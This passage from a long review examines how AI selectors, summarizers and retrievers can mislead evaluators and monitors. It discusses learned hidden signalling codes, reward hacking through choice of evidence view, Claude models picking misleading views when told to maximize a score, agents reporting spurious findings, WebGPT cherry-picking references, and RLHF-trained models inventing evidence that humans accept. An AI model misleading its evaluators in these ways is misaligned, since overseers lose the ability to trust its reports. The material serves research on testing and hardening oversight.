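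Accuracy on the training data is even less informative. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a selector pick about 10 percent of each beer review with no reward for accuracy. An evaluator trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data. A second evaluator, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58 percent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real information about the label. The first evaluator did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had overfitted. Testing on new cases detects overfitting, but it does not detect a stable code such as L2X's.

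A more direct test would keep the pixel positions the selector chose but scramble their values. An evaluator that relies on the values should then start to fail, while one that reads the positions as a code will perform as before.

### Training the evaluator on random views

Jethani and colleagues propose a different check, EVAL-X. They train an evaluator on views in which a coin flip decides whether each position is shown, so the pattern of shown positions carries no information about the label. (The judge in some early image debates also learned from random pixels.) With enough training, such an evaluator estimates the probability of each label from the shown values alone. The researchers then give it the views a trained selector chose. REAL-X, their selection method, uses this kind of evaluator from the start. The selector learns to choose views on which the evaluator does well, but the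 evaluator never learns from those views, so the two can't develop a code together.

| Method | Accuracy on digits with its own evaluator | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (another joint method) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4 percent is close to guessing. In a separate test on 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

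The figure for L2X may be somewhat too low because EVAL-X was scoring single-pixel views, which practically never occur in its training. Each of the 784 pixels is shown half the time, so a training view contains about 392 of them. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X's estimates on a problem with 11 variables, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections, and EVAL-X scored slightly below those models. Random views also work poorly for some records. If one of 400 log events is a failed test, a random view of 20 events includes it only 5 percent of the time, so the evaluator has few examples from which to learn what a failure means.

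A larger limitation is that EVAL-X is a naive evaluator by design, like the judge trained on random reports in the previous section. Training on random views stops an evaluator from learning a code, but one-sided evidence can still mislead it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this with movie reviews. They took a model's predicted label for each review and selected the ten tokens (words or parts of words) in the review most typical of that label. EVAL-X scored 83.7 percent on these selections, against 92.5 percent for the original model on full reviews. The difference was within the 10 percent margin they allowed before counting a selection as a code, and it almost disappeared with 100 tokens. One token was enough to pass the test when they could query the evaluator directly. Without that access, they trained approximate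 copies of the evaluator on the same data and passed with 50 tokens.

Many of these tokens are probably real evidence, since words typical of positive reviews bear on whether a review is positive. But the selection starts from a label and picks tokens that support it, so in a mixed review it could find support for the wrong label too.

### Adding a player that looks for codes

Other remedies add a component that discourages codes during training. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second evaluator that reads only what the selector left out. Training penalizes the selector unless this evaluator does worse than the first by a set margin. If the selector shows the first evaluator only a comma, the second can still use "gross" and "swamp water", so the selector does better by moving those words into the first evaluator's view.

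This works only if the view has room for most of the evidence. If dozens of events in a log reflect the same fault, a selector that can show only 20 events will leave many of them out whichever it picks. The second evaluator's result also doesn't show whether the first evaluator is using the contents of its view. A selector could show the telling words and still signal the answer through their number or position.

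Developers can apply the same idea after training, by removing the selected words and measuring how far the evaluator's confidence drops. Hsia and colleagues showed that an evaluator can be built to pass this test. They added a wrapper that recognizes whether the input is a full review, the selected words or the remainder, and adjusts the reported confidence accordingly. On movie reviews, one method's score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy on full reviews stayed the same. With the wrapper, even randomly selected words scored 0.65, while the best method without it scored only 0.38. They built the wrapper on purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. But developers who use the score as a training target shouldn't then trust it as a test.

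In class-wise adversarial rationalization, Chang and colleagues instead train selectors to pick evidence for a given class whether or not that class is correct. For the class "negative", one selector picks words from negative reviews and a rival picks words from positive ones. Each earns a reward when the evaluator judges that its words come from a negative review. If the first selector picks commas, the rival can copy it, because positive reviews contain just as many. The first selector does better with words like "gross", which the rival will seldom find in positive reviews.

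The argument that it prevents degeneration assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class and that the selector picks each word independently, but neither assumption holds for real text. When words tend to occur together, a selector may again be able to use uninformative ones.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) deals with such correlations directly. The system has an evaluator, Arthur, and two selectors, Merlin and Morgana. Merlin earns a reward when Arthur names the right class, and Morgana earns one when he names the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which selector chose the view and may answer "don't know".

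Developers can use test data to estimate two measures of Arthur's performance. Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right answer from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to mislead Arthur, meaning he either answers correctly or says "don't know".

An experiment with census records shows why soundness matters. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier, Arthur, to accept only men, let Merlin show one field per person, and penalized Merlin for showing the field for sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur kept discriminating by sex. When they required high soundness, a moderate penalty led Merlin to show the sex field again. A larger penalty kept the field hidden, but accuracy fell to 45 percent, close to chance, because Morgana made the code useless by showing working hours for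 men and education for women.

High completeness and soundness don't guarantee that the selected items are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images in two classes. The first class has six images that each show a different fish, and one image that shows six different fruits. The second has six images that each show one of those fruits, and one image that shows all six fish. Every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so on its own it is no evidence for either. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will classify 12 of the 14 images correctly. Morgana can mislead Arthur only on the two images with six items.

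This is possible because of what the paper calls asymmetric feature correlation (κ), which measures how far a set of items is concentrated in a few records of one class but spread over many records of the other. In the example, κ is 6 because the six fish appear together in one image in the second class but in six separate images in the first.

The guarantee concerns Merlin's average precision. For an item that Merlin has shown, precision is the share of all records containing it that belong to the same class as the record it came from. In the fish example it is one half. If ε_c and ε_s are the error rates for completeness and soundness in the worse of the two classes, and the classes are equally common, then

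precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/α).

The number α compares how well Morgana finds misleading items with how well Merlin finds useful ones. If Morgana is weak, α is low and the guarantee is looser.

Suppose Arthur fails on 5 percent of Merlin's selections and Morgana misleads Arthur in 1 percent of cases, with α = 1. The formula guarantees a precision of 94 percent if κ is 1, 85 percent if κ is 10 and only 44 percent if κ is 100. The same test results can therefore show that the evidence is good or show almost nothing, depending on κ. Nobody can currently confirm that a given dataset has a small κ, although Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin.

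Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, say that neither κ nor α can in general be estimated from data. They also found that the original method works poorly on complex images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a version that selects pixels reached only 15 percent completeness. Its soundness was 96 percent, but an evaluator can score well on soundness by answering "don't know" most of the time. Turan and colleagues got 83 percent completeness and nearly perfect soundness by converting each image into scores for named concepts and letting the selectors choose 32 of those. They treat the theoretical guarantee as motivation and don't measure precision in their experiments.

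### Leaks in methods designed to prevent them

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines leakage in a way that covers both codes and one-sided evidence. A selection leaks if, once the shown values are known, learning which selector chose them changes the probability of the label. If nothing leaks, a naive and a sceptical evaluator should draw the same conclusion from a view. The three reports for B in the previous section leak, because they convince the naive evaluator but barely move the sceptic. With a code, the sceptic can learn more than the naive evaluator.

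One small example in the paper amounts to counting heads in two coin tosses. The selector shows the first coin if both are heads, the second coin if exactly one is, and nothing if neither is. The evaluator can always give the correct total, although it never sees more than one coin.

Oosterhuis and colleagues then built a problem with ten yes-or-no variables, for which they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leaks. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a method called TabNet all exceeded that accuracy, so all four leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two variables, although the label depended on all ten.

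REAL-X is a surprising member of that list, since its evaluator never learns from selected views. The 20-report example suggests how REAL-X can end up there. Suppose a selector that is rewarded for correct verdicts reads all 20 reports and shows a naive evaluator three that support the majority. The evaluator will be right 96.7 percent of the time, as often as if it had read all 20, compared with 78.4 percent if it saw three random reports. The two components need no code for this, because the selector decides the case itself and then shows evidence that leads the evaluator to the same answer.

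A selector rules out leaks entirely only if the probability that it shows a set of items depends on nothing but the contents of those items. Oosterhuis and colleagues meet this condition with a method called SUWR, which opens items one step at a time. Each choice depends only on what is already open, and the selector can't withdraw an item later. It therefore makes its first choice before seeing any item, by the same rule for every record. On simulated data with 11 variables, SUWR matched or beat the accuracy of the four leaking methods. The researchers attribute this to less overfitting. In a code review, such a selector could start with the fault report and look up the events it mentions, like an investigator who knows no more than the evaluator. It couldn't go straight to a failed test in the log.

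Liu and colleagues look for codes by attacking the evaluator. They train a second selector, the attacker, to pick words from a positive review that make the evaluator answer "negative", or words from a negative review that make it answer "positive". If the evaluator has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can show it a period from a negative review. These attacks succeeded very often against a standard jointly trained system. When Liu and colleagues then trained the evaluator to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate fell to about 50 percent. A successful attack doesn't prove that there is a code, because many negative reviews contain some real praise that the attacker can show.

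Written explanations can have the same problem. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) report in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* that the explanations a language model generated for one task encoded the answer.

### Judges fine-tuned on a selector's output

Most of these experiments used classifiers of images, reviews or tables. Applying their results to AI oversight is an inference from how the components learn. A code can develop when the selector's reward depends on correct verdicts and the evaluator keeps learning from the views the selector chose.

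The billing company's judge was frozen, so it couldn't learn a code. Suppose the engineers fine-tune it every month on the selected events, with labels from people who have run the code, and reward the retriever whenever the judge's verdict matches the label. There are more than 10^33 ways to choose 20 events out of 400, and the retriever needs only two of them to signal "pass" or "fail". It might learn to include a certain documentation page whenever the tests had failed. If the summarizer passes on this signal, perhaps by mentioning the page, the judge's accuracy will rise because the retriever is reviewing the code for it. The engineers may conclude that the judge has become better at reviewing code, even though it would have no independent way to notice the retriever's errors.

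The same could happen when developers fine-tune a monitor on another model's condensed reasoning while rewarding that model for the monitor's accuracy. It could also happen in a system like *MEMENTO*, where one model writes notes and later reads them, and the reward for the final answer trains both steps. The model's notes might become a shorthand that a human overseer can't interpret.

Engineers who want to keep fine-tuning the judge can train a second judge on randomly chosen views and compare the accuracy of the two on the views the selector chooses. If the fine-tuned judge is far more accurate, it may have learned a code, but the second judge may also do worse because selected views are unfamiliar to it. Freezing the judge prevents it from learning a code, but a selector rewarded for approvals can then search for views that the frozen judge overrates.

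## Testing a fixed evaluator against a selector

Before developers rely on a fixed evaluator, they can measure how often a selector leads it to wrong verdicts, using cases whose true answers they know. For each case, they change only the rule that selects what the evaluator sees, and keep the full record, the evaluator, its instructions and its approval threshold the same. They then compare the verdicts under each rule with the true answer.

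The billing company could use old code changes where it now knows whether customers got correct invoices. Suppose 80 of these changes were faulty. The judge approves 12 of them (15 percent) when it reads one random draft summary of each, and 41 (51 percent) when it reads the highest-scoring of eight drafts. The engineers should also count the good changes the judge rejects and the cases it leaves undecided, since a selector can lower the error rate by making the judge decline to decide more often. With more cases, they can detect smaller differences.

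Some verdicts change by chance, so the test needs repeat runs with identical views. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured whether each recorded step of an agent that answers medical questions raised the likelihood a scoring model assigned to the correct answer. They scored every step both directly and with a model-written view added. The two methods disagreed about the direction of the change in 48.3 percent of comparisons, while repeat runs of the same method disagreed in 0.3 percent.

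A judge that developers access over a network may not stay fixed. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), the same prompts, used in August and again in October, led to the same decision on only 289 of 441 agent runs. Developers should therefore test all their selection rules in the same session.

### Sentences chosen to convince a judge

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, ran an early version of this test. They trained judge models on multiple-choice reading exams and assigned each answer its own evidence agent, a selector that quotes sentences from the passage to support that answer. At step *t*, the agent for answer *i* adds the sentence

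*e*(*i*, *t*) = argmax over *e′* of *p*(*i* | {*S*(*e′*)} ∪ *E*(*i*, *t* − 1), *Q*, *A*).

Here *S*(*e′*) is a candidate sentence, *E*(*i*, *t* − 1) is the set of sentences the agent has already chosen, *Q* is the question, and *A* is the list of answers. The judge's probability for answer *i* is *p*, and "argmax" picks the sentence that maximizes it. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the agent for a false answer runs the same search as the agent for the true one.

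A search agent tries every sentence on the judge and keeps the best one. A learned agent is a separate model that has learned to predict the judge's output, so it chooses a sentence without running the judge.

The researchers then replaced the judge with people. Each person saw a four-option question from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, with a single sentence in place of the passage. The table shows how often people picked the answer the agent was supporting, over 100 questions.

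| Who chose the sentence | Supported answer is right | Supported answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Search agent querying the judge | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Learned agent predicting the judge | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| People asked to find the best support | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Seeing one sentence from the passage nearly doubled the share of people who chose a wrong answer. The learned agent was as persuasive as the human selectors, even though it was trained using only a model's reactions.

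The learned agent also convinced people more often than the search agent that queried the same judge directly. Perez and colleagues suggest that search sometimes finds sentences that sway the judge for reasons people don't share. One passage describes a building once called South Tower and mentions a Xianmei Pavilion and a Sanzui Pavilion nearby. Search agents for the false answers "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower" each found a sentence that convinced the judge, although neither sentence was evidence for its answer. A learned agent has trouble predicting such quirks. It predicted best for sentences that strongly affected the judge, and people tended to find those sentences convincing too. The learned agent's advantage was modest, and on a second set of exams with much less training data, the two kinds of agent did about equally well.

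Search agents were especially good at convincing the judge they queried, so they give a better idea than learned agents do of the worst case for that judge. But a person who spot-checks the views might recognize that a search agent's sentence about a pavilion is irrelevant, and would be less likely to object to what a learned agent picks.

People answered up to 73.2 percent of the questions correctly when they read the sentences from all four agents together, and 82.3 percent when they read the whole passage, which was more than five times as long. They answered 69.7 percent correctly when they read sentences picked only for their similarity to the question, so competition between the agents added little to ordinary retrieval here.

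### Twelve views of one simulation

Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, applied the frozen-evaluator test to a scientific task with exact ground truth. They simulated equations that describe how a quantity such as heat moves and changes over time. A fixed program, the evaluator, then tried to recover each equation as one of the 92 combinations of one to three terms from a library of eight. It could identify an equation, report that the true equation lay outside the library, or return no verdict. Five of the six families of equations used only terms in the library, so rejecting the library was an error for them, while the sixth needed a term that the library lacked.

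The simulation data are multiplied by test functions, here waves of increasing frequency, and then summed. The evaluator receives only these sums. The selector can use 7, 13 or 25 samples in time and two, three, four or five test functions, which gives twelve permitted views, all from the same unaltered data.

A public score rewards the selector for decisive verdicts. The score depends mainly on the residual, which is the best-fitting equation's error on held-out data. The evaluator rejects the library if the residual is at least 0.20, and can identify an equation only if the residual is at most 0.05. Either verdict earns 10 points plus a bonus. The bonus for a rejection is residual/0.20 − 1, capped at 4, while the bonus for an identification is at most 1.

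In the paper's worked case, the simulated material drifts and spreads. With 25 samples and two test functions, the evaluator finds both correct terms with a residual of 0.006, and the view scores 10.87. With seven samples and five test functions, the residual is 0.953, and the evaluator reports that the library lacks a necessary term. This view scores 10 + (0.953/0.20 − 1), or 13.77. Seven samples are too few to follow the fastest wave, so the sums are wrong, and the evaluator treats the numerical error as missing physics. Of the twelve views, nine lead to the correct equation, two lead to no verdict, and one, which has the highest score, leads to a wrong verdict.

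The researchers repeated this with 1,800 cases, including 1,500 where the library was complete. When the selector always took the highest-scoring view, the evaluator rejected the library in every case, so it was right only in the other 300. The paper's counts for the separate views imply that a view picked at random would have caused a false rejection in 12 percent of the 1,500 cases. Oikonomou and Raonic call the selector's behavior evidence-view gaming, a form of reward hacking that uses only permitted choices of view.

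### The selector's instructions

Three Claude models also served as selectors. Each model saw the twelve views tabulated with their verdicts, diagnostics and scores, and had to choose one view in a single reply. Only the stated goal changed. The table gives the number of wrong verdicts in 180 cases with a complete library.

| Goal given to the selector | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
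|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximize the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

At the 12 percent rate, random picks would cause about 22 errors. Models that aimed for accuracy caused fewer, so they chose better than chance. The same models became almost perfectly misleading when told to report missing physics, which was not part of the instruction to maximize the score.

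In separate calls, the researchers asked each model which view it trusted least. Opus named the view with seven samples and five test functions in 188 of 216 cases. It had chosen that view in 2 of those 188 cases when asked to be accurate and in 175 when asked to report missing physics. The other two models showed the same pattern. Since the calls were separate, they don't show what a model believed or intended when it made its choice. A model's distrust of a view also doesn't prove that the view's verdict is wrong. Only 180 of the 216 cases had a complete library, so the rejection was correct in at least eight of the cases where Opus named this view.

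An earlier trial with 24 cases shows that a more obedient selector can do more harm. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rarely chose the highest-scoring view even though it was instructed to, and 22 of its 24 choices led to correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the highest-scoring view every time, and 20 of its 24 choices led to wrong verdicts.

In these experiments, models mostly from one company had to choose from a ready-made table. Agents that build their own analyses behave similarly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question, told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, and varied only a short statement of the agent's beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raises support for the welfare state, while agents with the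 opposite belief tended to report that it lowers support. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection.

An AI reviewer saw a summary of each reported analysis and passed 137 of 160. For 31 of the 40 analyses in a smaller sample, most of the human experts who reviewed the analysis passed it. The reviewers may have been right about each method, since many of the analyses were defensible, but they did not have the other 99 results. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with a model from OpenAI.

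A significance test is also a fixed evaluator, and *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured what happens when an agent chooses the analysis being tested. The researchers simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect. If the agents had fixed their analysis in advance, about 5 percent of results would have looked significant. The researchers asked four recent agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and didn't tell them to mislead, but the agents still reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time.

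### What turns a choice of view into a wrong verdict

In the equation experiments, the score favoured the harmful view because a large residual earned a large bonus, whether it came from missing physics or from poor sampling. In the worked case, the false rejection would still have won with both bonuses limited to 1, scoring 11.00 against 10.87 for the correct identification. Oikonomou and Raonic later tried 289 settings of two constants in the score. The best reduced false rejections from all 180 cases to 13 and still caught all 36 equations that had a missing term. They found these settings after seeing the results, so the settings might do worse on new cases, but the improvement shows that much of the damage came from the reward.

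Selecting views by score can cause harm only if a harmful view is available and scores well. In a preliminary experiment with five test functions and no selector, the evaluator falsely rejected all 600 complete libraries at seven samples, 27 at 13 samples and 13 at 25. At seven samples, it couldn't detect the problem from the view itself, because the residual ranked a genuine rejection above a false one only 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. At 25 samples, the residual separated the two perfectly.

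Language-model judges also have weak points, and one extra line can be enough to expose them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the text of both standards, and the researchers varied a line from a register of replacements. For 24 of the replaced standards, they deleted the link from the register, so the line described the old standard as still in force.

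| Judge | Errors caught from the two texts alone (of 24) | Errors caught with the faulty register line added (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges still had both documents. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models, but also brought some false alarms. Shah and colleagues removed the links at random, so their results show what a selector could exploit, but not how often one would find it.

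A model-written view can also include support that the record doesn't contain. In a follow-up, Zhang and Li examined 100 generated views of records from before the agent had retrieved any evidence. A program found claims of support for at least one specific answer in 97 of them. After the researchers told the model writing the views to use only explicit evidence and to mark what was missing, the program found no such claims.

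An evaluator may give a verdict even when it has the option to withhold one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four judges on 150 claims with mixed evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", and the prompt forbade them to take a side when evidence conflicted, but they took one on 21 to 48 percent of the claims. When asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges said yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. As with the trust rankings, a model could recognize the problem in one call and fail to act on it in another. Missing evidence causes the same kind of error. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small judge still reached a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims when it saw only evidence written for other claims.

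As with the eight draft summaries, a selector with more views to choose from has more chances to find one that misleads the evaluator. In the equation experiments, the twelve views excluding the worst one caused false rejections 4 percent of the time on average. If every view had a 4 percent chance of misleading the evaluator, independently of the others, at least one of twelve would do so in 39 percent of cases and at least one of 100 in 98 percent. These figures are too high because real views of the same record tend to fail together, but an agent that can fit 100 models still has far more options to search than one with a fixed set of views. Developers can vary the number of views in the test to see how quickly errors increase, or use quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring options.

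### Requiring agreement or fixing the view

Oikonomou and Raonic tried two rules that limit the selector's choice. The agreement rule groups the views by number of samples, so each group has four views, one for each number of test functions. A group qualifies only if all four views give the same definite verdict and, when that verdict identifies an equation, the same terms. If several groups qualify, the rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest. If none does, it gives no verdict. In the worked case, the four seven-sample views disagree, so the rule can't return the false rejection, and both finer groups agree on the correct equation.

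The fixed-view rule always uses 25 samples and five test functions. The researchers compared both rules with the highest-scoring view on the main cases and on PDEBench, a public collection of simulations by other researchers.

| Rule | Main cases (1,800): right / wrong / undecided | PDEBench (900): right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring view | 300 / 1,500 / 0 | 828 / 72 / 0 |
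| Four views must agree | 1,435 / 3 / 362 | 645 / 0 / 255 |
| Fixed fine view | 1,442 / 41 / 317 | 900 / 0 / 0 |

In the main cases, most of the improvement came from removing the selector's choice. The fixed view alone cut the errors from 1,500 to 41. Requiring agreement cut them to three and still gave a verdict in 79.89 percent of cases, slightly fewer than the fixed view did.

On PDEBench the fixed view was right every time, and the agreement rule left more than a quarter of the cases undecided. The highest-scoring view failed differently here, with the evaluator accepting an equation that lacked diffusion, the term for spreading, in 69 of its 72 errors. The selector had chosen 25 samples and two test functions, the same settings that gave the right answer in the worked case. The wrong equation fitted better, with a typical residual of 0.003 compared with 0.009 for the correct equation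 in the fixed view. A view that is safe for one kind of record can therefore mislead on another, and a good fit within a chosen view is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

The fixed view had an advantage on PDEBench because the researchers had already checked, on other simulations, that the evaluator worked there with an even finer view. Three other planned data sets failed this kind of check. The agreement rule gives little protection when the evaluator itself is unreliable. In a separate two-dimensional test, the evaluator was right in only 57 percent of noiseless cases, even with its finest view. Among 11,000 cases with a complete library, the agreement rule gave 6,761 wrong verdicts and no right ones. The main results hold for noise of up to 0.5 percent, but at 5 percent the agreement rule was wrong in 155 of 240 cases.

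All of these data are simulated, and the selector could only pick from prescribed views. Nobody has tested the agreement rule against an agent that constructs its own views and tries to make four of them agree on a false verdict.

For the billing company, a fixed view could be the changed code and the complete output of the last test run. The evaluator would then see the failed leap-year test, whatever the retriever and summarizer would have shown it. This view would not help with a fault that no test covers.

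If the choice has to stay open, developers can sometimes measure the selector's preference and correct for it. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random subsamples of its data and record how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable and when it doesn't. Suppose an agent reports a *p*-value of 0.02, meaning that a result this strong would occur 2 percent of the time if there were no effect. The agent picks the same analysis in 60 percent of the subsamples where the result looks at least that strong, and in 20 percent of the others. The corrected value is

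0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.058,

which no longer meets the usual threshold of 0.05. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent. It doesn't require any knowledge of how the agent searches, but the agent has to describe its analysis accurately and choose in much the same way on smaller samples. It also has to pick the same analysis often enough to count, which is unlikely if the request was as open as "find me something interesting".

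## Checking references and summaries written for an evaluator

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to collect the evidence that people would use to grade its answers. They gave the model a text-only web browser and questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links, scroll through pages and quote passages. The program saved each quoted passage as a reference, with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved references.

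People then compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its references, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In 56 percent of comparisons, people preferred these answers to ones written by humans who had used the same browser.

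Nakano and colleagues collected references because it is easier to check whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But the model that wrote the answers also chose the passages, and people's preferences shaped how it did both. Each of the 64 attempts could visit different pages, so picking the best answer also meant picking among 64 sets of references. The researchers suggest that this wider search is one reason the method worked well. They also warn that their procedure rewards models that "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They see an early sign of this in the model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes.

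### What a citation can establish

Later systems, often called deep research agents, run many searches and write long reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations of 14 models. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time.

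Fewer of the models' cited claims passed the check when they could search more. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79 percent with a limit of two tool calls to 17 percent with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. Some of the failures may come from the checking method, which treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. Still, a reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has learned little about whether the claim is right.

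A citation can also accurately report a poor source, which an outsider may even have planted to mislead the system. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes one citation that faithfully reported an unsuitable source and another that attributed an invented claim to an authoritative source.

Even a well-supported answer can leave out one side of a debate. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, gave public systems 168 questions on contested topics, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. In August 2025, five deep research modes gave one-sided answers to between 55 and 95 percent of these questions. GPT-5's mode had the best support, with 12.5 percent of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source, but 55 percent of its answers were one-sided.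 It could also give a one-sided answer to each of two questions that framed the same debate in opposite ways. Checking each citation therefore won't reveal the missing side. These figures don't show that the systems hid evidence to win approval, since a question that asks why something can't work invites a one-sided answer.

Highlighting the supporting passages doesn't seem to help readers find contradicting evidence either. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people whether to accept sentences from an answer, with the full sources beside it. Some sentences had evidence both for and against them, and the right decision was not to accept them as written. People made that decision 27.9 percent of the time with plain sources and 23.4 percent with the supporting passages highlighted, a difference that could be due to chance. They made it 51.9 percent of the time when the contradicting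 passages were highlighted too. The highlights came from human annotators, so software errors don't explain the result.

### Training a model on people's approval

The WebGPT researchers warned about the behavior that human approval might reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's verdicts. In their reading task, a small model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In their programming task, another small model wrote a program.

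They trained the reading model against two reward models in separate runs. One predicted people's judgments of such arguments, and the other predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. In the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

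New evaluators then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after training. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted before and after training |
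|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin flip.

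Selected and invented evidence both played a part. The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The models also picked real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the error hard to catch even for people who checked the passage. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, and their logical errors were subtler. Wen and colleagues analysed these arguments qualitatively, so the table shows the effect of optimizing the whole argument, not of selecting evidence alone.

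The trained model's programs were good at passing the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it was easier to read, and the evaluator could find its error.

Models trained with true correctness as the reward became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the damage came from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. Both models had about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. More time, or a critic that points out flaws, might reduce the effect.

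### False statements and omissions in summaries

A reader can check a false statement in a summary against the record, but an omission gives the reader nothing to look up. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both from a hospital tool. One summary listed a heart-valve condition as moderate when it was listed as severe in the notes. Another left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it summarized.

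Ten doctors commented on 147 of the tool's summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and false information five times. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only about 8,000 tokens, so it never read the notes that contained some of the missing information. The doctors could report only the omissions they noticed.

Newer models still leave things out. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used 5,000 hospital stays to train and test a model that predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. They then looked for highly ranked sentences that were missing from summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 stays. On average, 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful omissions according to at least one doctor. The number would be lower if both had to agree, but there may be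 more omissions outside the top ten.

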